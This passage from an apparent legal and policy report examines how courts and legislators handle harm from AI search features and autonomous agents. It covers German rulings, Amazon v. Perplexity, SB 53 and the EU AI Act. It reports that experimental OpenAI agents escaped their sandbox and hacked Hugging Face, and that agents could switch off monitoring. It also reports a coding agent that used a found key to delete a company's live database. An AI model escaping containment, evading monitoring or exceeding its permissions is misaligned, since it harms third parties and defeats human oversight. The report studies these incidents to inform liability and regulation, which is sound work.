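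The Munich judges had to distinguish their case from two decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That court had held that a search engine generally has to act only after someone alerts it to a violation, and that for ordinary results the violation must be obvious. It reasoned partly that nobody can use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges answered that people can manage without AI overviews, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources. They added that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since none of the linked websites had made the false claim.

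Google argued that sensible readers know to check AI text against the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a complete and false statement even if the article inside corrects it. They added that a summary everyone had to check would be of little use. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considered the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

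In the Berlin case, a company in a cosmetics group objected to AI-written answers that listed cheaper imitations, known in German as "scent twins", of its perfume brands. The published judgment omits the defendant's name but identifies it as the search engine operator from *Google France*. On 1 June the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) refused an injunction because the operator had not "used" the trade marks.

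The Berlin judges reasoned from the keyword cases. They held that the operator merely creates the technical conditions for showing other people's content, as the CJEU had said of keyword sales in *Google France*, and does not control what the AI texts say. Under the *Louboutin* test, they found it far-fetched that a reasonable user would connect the search engine's own services with the perfumes it mentions. Advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared directly above the AI text, but the judges followed *Google France* and gave no weight to the operator's income from them.

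The results can be reconciled because the legal claims and the facts differed. The Munich claim was about a company's reputation, which German law protects against false statements from anyone, while the Berlin claim required a particular kind of commercial use. In the Berlin case, sellers of imitations had actually compared their products with the famous perfumes, so the perfume company could sue them, just as a trade mark owner after *Google France* could sue the advertiser, whereas the Munich publisher could sue only Google.

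Some of the reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Munich court held that Google controls the AI and must answer for what it produces, while the Berlin court held that the operator has no decisive influence on the content. The Berlin judges also thought that users see an AI text as a new format for search results, even when it cites no sources, whereas the Munich judges thought that users have no particular reason to check it. The Berlin court cited no survey and inferred what users understand mostly from the links and the layout. Franklyn and Hyman found that most people misread Google's results page, which is a reason to distrust that kind of inference, though they studied a much older version of the page.

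Both rulings are from courts of first instance in urgent proceedings. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management. German law does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction cases, so a ruling for the whole country would have to come from ordinary proceedings, which take longer.

### Quick answers to narrow questions

These courts ruled quickly. The Berlin court ruled about four months after the application, and the Munich court less than four months after the publisher's first complaint. The Ninth Circuit's opinion came less than twenty months after Comet's release, while the keyword cases took years to produce a binding ruling. All three proceedings began with a request for an urgent order, and the main dispute in each was about what the law meant.

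| Measure | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | German rulings on AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first ruling | About four months, to the injunction of March 2026. The Ninth Circuit vacated it. | About four months in each case, to 28 May and 1 June 2026. |
| Time to a first binding appellate ruling | Nine months, to August 2026, in the Ninth Circuit only and on "access" only. | Neither ruling is appellate. Google announced an appeal in Munich. |
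| Time to settled doctrine | Not settled. Authorisation and tort claims remain open, and Amazon disputes the facts behind the ruling. | Not settled. The two courts disagree about who controls an AI text and how users understand it. |
| Fit with the technology on arrival | Good for a browser on the user's computer, doubtful for one in a data centre. | Good in Munich, where the order prohibits statements whatever model writes them. Less certain in Berlin, where the result depends on how users see the page. |

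The Munich order will likely stay useful longer than the American ruling. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. Since the software writes a new text for every search, an order tied to one version of the system would have been useless within weeks. An order against making certain false claims remains useful after an update because it covers the conduct that caused the harm.

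The Ninth Circuit's ruling is what Rubin and Galanter would expect, since both companies cared about the precedent. *Moffatt* looks like an exception, since an ordinary customer pursued a small claim to judgment. He could do so because the online tribunal was cheap, which is also why his win created no binding precedent. *Moffatt* does support Dickinson's view of general principles, because the tribunal needed only the ordinary law on careless false statements. Under the CFAA, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit had to work out what it means to enter a computer when the work is split between the customer's browser and the developer's servers.

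*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's analysis for retailers, called the August ruling "an early and influential guidepost". *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, was similarly careful, saying the ruling "potentially offers" developers some protection. A developer whose shopping agent runs on the customer's own computer can probably operate in the nine western states without losing a CFAA case. But the developer could still face a tort claim there, and a court in New York could read the CFAA differently.

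## Lawsuits over agents that harm third parties

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to, whereas Perplexity could point to a customer who had sent its assistant shopping. Hugging Face was a third party, meaning that it neither built nor used the agents that caused the harm. It had no part in the test, so it had no contract with OpenAI about it and no warning of it.

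### From the intrusion to the first lawsuits

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July. It rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and told the police, as Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap*. Its staff could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but they did not know whose it was until OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. About 700 agents had allegedly carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

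Both companies disclosed the incident voluntarily. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy on advanced models would have required anyone to tell the public or even the government.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, soon said his company would not sue for now and asked for changes in the law instead, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Under Shavell's conditions, one would have expected a lawsuit, since the victim was a company with a traceable loss and the defendant could pay. But Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that a company that doesn't sue may have recovered its losses privately, and that outsiders can't tell whether it has. A private payment would set no precedent.

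Instead, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, as MLex reported in *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they also asked the company to protect staff who report wrongdoing and to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe. Their letter lacked the force of a court order, but it came within three weeks of the intrusion, when the experimental models and their logs probably still existed.

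The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation in September, served its own subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November, exactly four months after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

### California v. OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two old areas of law. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

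Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models to experiment with them, ran them in a test environment with exploitable flaws, and told the public that it was monitoring them constantly. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. OpenAI has since told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and other material that was mostly public already.

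California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the risky conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions.

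The penalties could be small or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. The Unfair Competition Law has long capped them at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading messages to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its misleading marketing messages about pelvic mesh. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for what it told the public than for what its agents did. Penalties go to the government, so Hugging Face would still pay for its own repairs.

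The order to change practices matters more for safety, and it depends largely on the nuisance claim, whose prospects are hard to judge. A California appeals court accepted public nuisance claims against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in a settlement in 2019. If Bonta's suit takes only as long as the median federal case that goes to trial, a judgment will come in about September 2029. A finding about what OpenAI did in July 2026 would still be accurate by then, but instructions for building a 2026 test environment would be of little use.

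A few days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups brought a wider case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks only for an injunction. It lists other incidents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property, so the groups may have trouble getting past a motion to dismiss.

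### Intent and the anti-hacking statute

The CFAA looks like the obvious law for a break-in. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that OpenAI's own account describes its agents doing things the statute would ordinarily prohibit a person from doing. The issue that decided Amazon's case would probably cause Hugging Face less trouble, because OpenAI set the task and ran the agents in its own research environment. It could not easily argue that a customer, rather than OpenAI, had broken in.

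But the statute punishes intentional access. Even its provisions on reckless or accidental damage require intentional access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The law can transfer intent in some situations. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, gives the example of a man ordering his dog to attack someone. The dog can't form a criminal intent, so the man's intent counts instead, but this reasoning works only if the man had criminal intent.

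Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, and doubted that they would succeed. Bonta's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both staff who saw the warning signs and carried on, who may have been reckless, and staff who overlooked them, who were only careless. Carelessness is not enough for a hacking crime. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya asks whether releasing a harmful system recklessly or negligently should be an offence, something Parliament did not have in mind when it passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990.

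### Weil's gap

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI agent could do something the law would punish in a person "and yet no one could be liable" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit on the job. Weil gives the example of a nightclub and its bouncer. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do better on an internal test, the company would have had to pay, however carefully it had supervised him. AI models are not employees, so a victim must show that the company itself did something wrong.

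Some officials and scholars deny that an agent's independence should matter. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately attach to people or companies, but they also reject the view of AI as a mere tool, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Their second point is in tension with the Ninth Circuit's description of Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person". That description helped the court decide who had entered Amazon's site, but it is little help when a tool does something nobody wanted.

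*We should push for no-fault liability* proposes closing the gap by attributing the agent's conduct to its developer. Courts would then treat the July intrusion as if OpenAI itself had hacked Hugging Face. A critic replied there that this goes too far, because courts can award punitive damages well above the loss for deliberate wrongdoing, while negligence law would already make OpenAI pay for the harm it did.

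The critic is right if Hugging Face could prove negligence, and Bonta's allegations suggest that it might be able to. Weil's argument is much stronger when a developer took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of its agent. A negligence claim against that developer would fail, even though the victim would be just as badly off.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. AFP reported that OpenAI's developers had not anticipated that the models would leave their test environment. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

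OpenAI's public defence both helps and hurts it. If every major lab had identified the problem, it seems unfair to sue only one of them, but it's also harder to argue that nobody could have expected it. Showing that other labs took no more care wouldn't be a sufficient defence either, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held two tugboats at fault for lacking working radio receivers, even though few tugs carried them.

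Calo expects the argument that such harm was unforeseeable to work only once. OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but later defendants could not, because proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Case law can keep up this way without a court ruling, because the incident itself raised the standard of care for every developer that read about it. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three websites during tests, so at least two companies are now on notice.

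Plaintiffs will still need evidence of what went wrong inside the company, though Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that they can sometimes do without it. She told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. That inference relies on knowing that a properly built car stops at red lights. It works less well for an experimental model, because nobody knows how often a careful lab would lose control of its agents. OpenAI's 80 incidents could mean that it was careless or that containment is very difficult.

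Hugging Face would face another obstacle, which commentary on the case mostly overlooks. Its known losses are the cost of investigators and rebuilt machines, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, as the construction cases showed. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not damaged their property. A judge would have to decide whether a compromised server counts as damaged property, an old and rather technical question that could determine the outcome of the first real case on AI agents.

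### Liability without fault

Negligence also leaves victims with losses that reasonable care cannot prevent, a problem Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. Suppose a test has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $1 million. A better barrier would cost $300,000 and halve the chance. A developer that omits it is negligent, because the barrier would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. With the barrier in place, outsiders still face an expected loss of $500,000 each time the test runs, and the developer owes them nothing. If the test is worth $400,000 to the developer after paying for the barrier, the developer will run it even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

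Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so the developer would cancel the test. It would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangers, whereas under a negligence rule, an internal study that reveals a risk may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew. Several of Bonta's allegations rely on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring, and other developers may publish less as a result.

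Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI should carry strict liability, as keeping wild animals already does. American courts also apply strict liability to blasting and a few other uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Experimental training by a handful of companies might qualify, but an office agent that files invoices would not, because millions of people use such agents. Courts also usually look for a risk of physical harm, so the category would fit an attack on a power station better than one on a website. A court could stretch the category, but judges took decades to settle which activities belong in it.

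Product liability is another form of strict liability, and plaintiffs have made considerable progress with it in suits over chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against the company behind Character.AI to proceed, treating its app as a product where the complaint concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The next month the Superior Court of California grouped several suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Later complaints, such as Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), almost routinely plead defective design and failure to warn. The suit Florida filed in June also includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

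This doesn't help Hugging Face much, because the models that attacked it were experimental and product liability normally applies only to products that have been put on the market. Product liability could help someone harmed by an agent that a business buys next year.

### Several companies and one mistake

In July OpenAI was the agents' developer, operator and only user, so it had nobody else to blame. Most accidents will involve more parties. In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into an access problem, used a key it had found in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage that held the company's live database. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a separate cloud company held the data.

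A car rental firm that lost its bookings as a result would have a contract only with PocketOS, which had left a powerful key unsecured but might be too small to pay damages. PocketOS could blame Cursor for letting the agent delete things without asking. Cursor could blame Anthropic's model, and Anthropic could answer that Cursor chose the tools and permissions. The cloud company could have kept backups somewhere safer. Any of these companies could have prevented the loss, and each holds only some of the records.

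Lior thinks the leading labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with the companies that host and deploy their models bearing a share if their choices contributed to the harm. That is a sensible starting point, though it doesn't give a jury percentages for dividing liability. Companies can settle some of that division among themselves by contract. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's share prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. An injured outsider isn't party to those contracts, but they affect whether the company she sues can afford to pay her.

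### The case for relying on lawsuits

The Trump administration has treated liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. The argument has merit because a duty to pay for harm covers each new version a developer releases without having to be amended.

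The argument assumes that creators are liable, but the gap Weil identifies is a reason to doubt that. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) defends liability in reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thought it premature to rely on existing tort law while the field's norms were still forming, and who feared that differing state rules would burden small developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes in the law. Weil and Bessent want roughly the same incentive but disagree about whether American law already provides it.

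The officials who bring the lawsuits have less faith in them. In September Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for government investigations of incidents, with direct access to company records (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026, and earlier releases). They also wanted Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. Bonta sued OpenAI seven weeks later, but he evidently did not think that suing would be enough.

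The White House has gone beyond lawsuits. Stanciuc reports that on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Liability works only if victims know whom to sue, so even supporters of liability have some reason to want companies to be required to report incidents.

### Statutes that change the question

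Legislators can shorten the wait for case law by changing what a plaintiff has to prove. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both were still proposals when Stanciuc described them on 10 October 2026. Other senators from both parties want both the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

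Rapid changes in AI agents would complicate cases under the Hawley–Murphy bill more than under Trahan's draft. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a court would have to decide which limits were reasonable for a given model at a given time, and the answer could change with every release. Plaintiffs would not have to prove intent, but experts would still argue over what was reasonable. Trahan's draft would rely less on facts that go out of date, because a court would ask whose agent caused the harm and what the harm was, much as it would if someone's tiger had injured a person. However, a developer would have to pay even for accidents it could not have prevented, which might drive small companies out of the market or lead large ones to withhold useful agents.

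The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Manufacturers remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates or leave in place by failing to supply security updates. That rule suits AI agents well because they have often been updated by the time they cause harm.

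Hugging Face could not have used the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, it excludes data used for professional purposes, and OpenAI had not put the experimental models on the market. The AI Liability Directive would have applied more widely, easing the burden of proof in ordinary fault-based claims for any type of damage or victim. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A business harmed by an agent in Europe must therefore rely mostly on national fault law, which differs from country to country.

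### What damages can't repair

Even with better rules, agents could cause some harm that money can't undo. One incident in the two California suits is unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If an agent copies a patient's records, money may compensate her but can't make them private again. Both suits ask for an injunction because it can in principle prevent a repetition. But to enforce it, a judge would have to supervise experiments at a company whose own staff did not notice that hundreds of agents had left.

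The largest losses might exceed what any company or insurer can pay. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its current insurance may also be insufficient, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast. But it is a problem for proposals to back strict liability with compulsory insurance, because insurers can price only the losses they are willing to cover. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far more ordinary kind of loss.

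Some incidents are never connected to a developer. Hugging Face employs people who understand AI models, yet for five days it did not know whose agents had attacked it. A hospital or a public library might never find out. If outsiders traced only one incident in four, courts could restore the developer's incentive to take care by multiplying damages by four, but they would need to know how many incidents had gone untraced. OpenAI told California that there had been more than 80 incidents in total, but according to Bonta it has not answered his detailed questions about them.

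## Rules set in advance: what the record shows so far

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI developers to report safety incidents, but the law did not cover this one. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They don't have to tell the public.

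### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the second is loss of control over a model. Both count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

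The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, and its known costs were far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may overstate the exclusion, which covers tests designed to elicit deception, because OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. But OpenAI could reply that its models exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone.

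The problem was a definition that covers a loss of control only if somebody gets hurt. Without that condition, it could have covered this attack and many of the 80-odd other times OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing. The 15-day limit wasn't the problem, since OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face detected the attack.

California's legislators had already passed a broader definition in SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, provided the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This definition might well have covered the intrusion, and developers would have had 72 hours to report it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, after Wiener had softened it to overcome industry opposition.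 The gap therefore resulted at least as much from political compromise as from poor foresight.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was not finished. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. That review covers the definitions of the models and developers subject to the law, but not the definition of an incident.

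### How long the EU's AI Act has taken

The EU's AI Act covers much more than SB 53 and has taken much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in June 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and the rest in August 2027.

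The first two stages began on time. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed an amending law that would delay the high-risk duties, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text, moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before most of the duties would have begun.

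The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, and published only a draft in May. Its guidelines on the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI came out 13 days before those duties began, based on the dates in Piñeiro (2026), *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

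The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

Even then, systems already on sale when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. For example, a company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling it without complying, but may lose the exemption if it switches the agent to a new model. Because developers update agents so often, the exemption may not last long. But it gives the company a reason to keep an old model when a newer one might be much safer.

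The rules on general-purpose models are further along and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, although its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

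### Intended use and computing power

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by the use their makers intend. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Makers of most other systems have much lighter duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI.

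Two agents built on the same model can face very different rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the laws that apply to them. It classes an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but generally not one that writes and deploys code, which still has to meet transparency rules and perhaps a separate EU law on cybersecurity. On that reading, the high-risk duties would not have covered the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

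For the models inside agents, the Act uses computing power as a rough measure of capability. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate the number as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With twice as many parameters it would be well over. The developer would then have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

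Gardhouse and colleagues find that both tests fit agents poorly, because an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions people give it after training. Suppose one business connects the smaller model to its payment system, while another uses the larger one only to answer staff questions about holidays. The smaller model could do far more damage, but only the larger one is presumed to pose systemic risk.

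Intended use can also be hard to determine. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study came out before legislators had finished the Act, so the figure is only a rough guide. But some agents are still hard to classify. An agent that analyses leases may look like ordinary office software until a lease leads to a lawsuit and the agent starts weighing evidence.

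Some of the high-risk duties also assume simpler software. Makers must declare how accurate a system is, but there may be no single correct answer when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. They must provide a stop button or something similar, but stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made. Although makers must design for human oversight, the Act does not clearly require the businesses using an agent to adopt all the recommended measures.

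### Whether the Act's general duties can cover agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are broad enough that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its autonomy or tool use, which partly answers the objection about computing power. Nannini and colleagues argue that legislators chose neutral wording so that they would not have to redefine AI whenever the technology changed.

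Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture what agents do autonomously, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) would close part of the gap over intended use. A general-purpose agent would count as high-risk unless its maker consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material suggested otherwise. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft also treats several agents that feed one decision as a single system, so a company could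 not avoid the rules by having one agent read CVs and another score them. But foreseeable misuse alone would not make a system high-risk.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with agents more directly. Developers who sign it agree to test their most advanced models with tools attached and to assess the risk of losing control of them, which is very close to what went wrong in July.

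The Commission's critics mostly accept that the Act applies to agents but object that its requirements don't suit agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet those requirements. If that is right, selling such an agent for use in hiring will be unlawful from December 2027, unless it is already exempt. This is an advantage over case law, because a court could reach the same result only after a rejected applicant had sued.

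### Ways of keeping rules current

Since nobody can foresee every change in agents, much depends on how quickly officials can revise the rules.

The Commission can amend some parts of the Act itself through delegated acts, using powers that legislators have given it. It can add uses to the high-risk list or change the computing threshold. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Even three months is longer than the average interval between Anthropic's recent Mythos releases.

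The wait can be much longer than that. An older delegated act took three years and nine months to have legal effect. The Commission used it in October 2021 to require makers of internet-connected devices, such as baby monitors, to protect them against hacking. The duties were supposed to start in August 2024, but the Commission postponed them to August 2025 because the standards weren't ready.

Codes of practice are faster. The code for general-purpose models took nine months to draft, with more than a thousand people and organisations taking part. It came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late but before the duties began. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. The code leaves developers to choose measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". This wording keeps the code from going out of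 date quickly, but it also lets two developers read the same commitment differently. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret a single commitment about who inside a company is responsible for managing risk.

The code's legal weight is also unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a developer who follows it is presumed to have complied with the Act. The European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that codes of practice create no such presumption, though developers can rely on approved codes to show that they comply.

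Technical standards do create that presumption, so their absence matters. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and expects them by the end of 2026, about three and a half years later. By January 2026, only one of the seven main drafts had completed its public consultation. Nannini and colleagues found that new research on attacks against agents had arrived too late for the drafters of the cybersecurity standard to use. Parts of that standard could therefore be out of date when it is published.

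Periodic review can lead to quicker changes when the harm is obvious. The Act requires the Commission to keep its list of banned practices under review. Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Legislators responded by adding a ban on AI systems that produce such images, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes. They could attach the ban to the Omnibus because it was already under negotiation. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal.

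The ban covers systems intended to produce the images, and systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The second part is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so it should still apply as image generators change, but it leaves developers less certain what they must do.

A rule with an expiry clause lapses unless legislators renew it. In 1998 the US Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years while it worked out how to tax online business. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry clause can force legislators to vote again but not to reconsider the rule. The clause in the AI Act is weaker, because the Commission's power to make delegated acts lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

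### Three federal proposals

Members of the US Congress want a regulator that can act before a dangerous model reaches the public. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three such proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

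The proposals differ in what else the regulator could do before a release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
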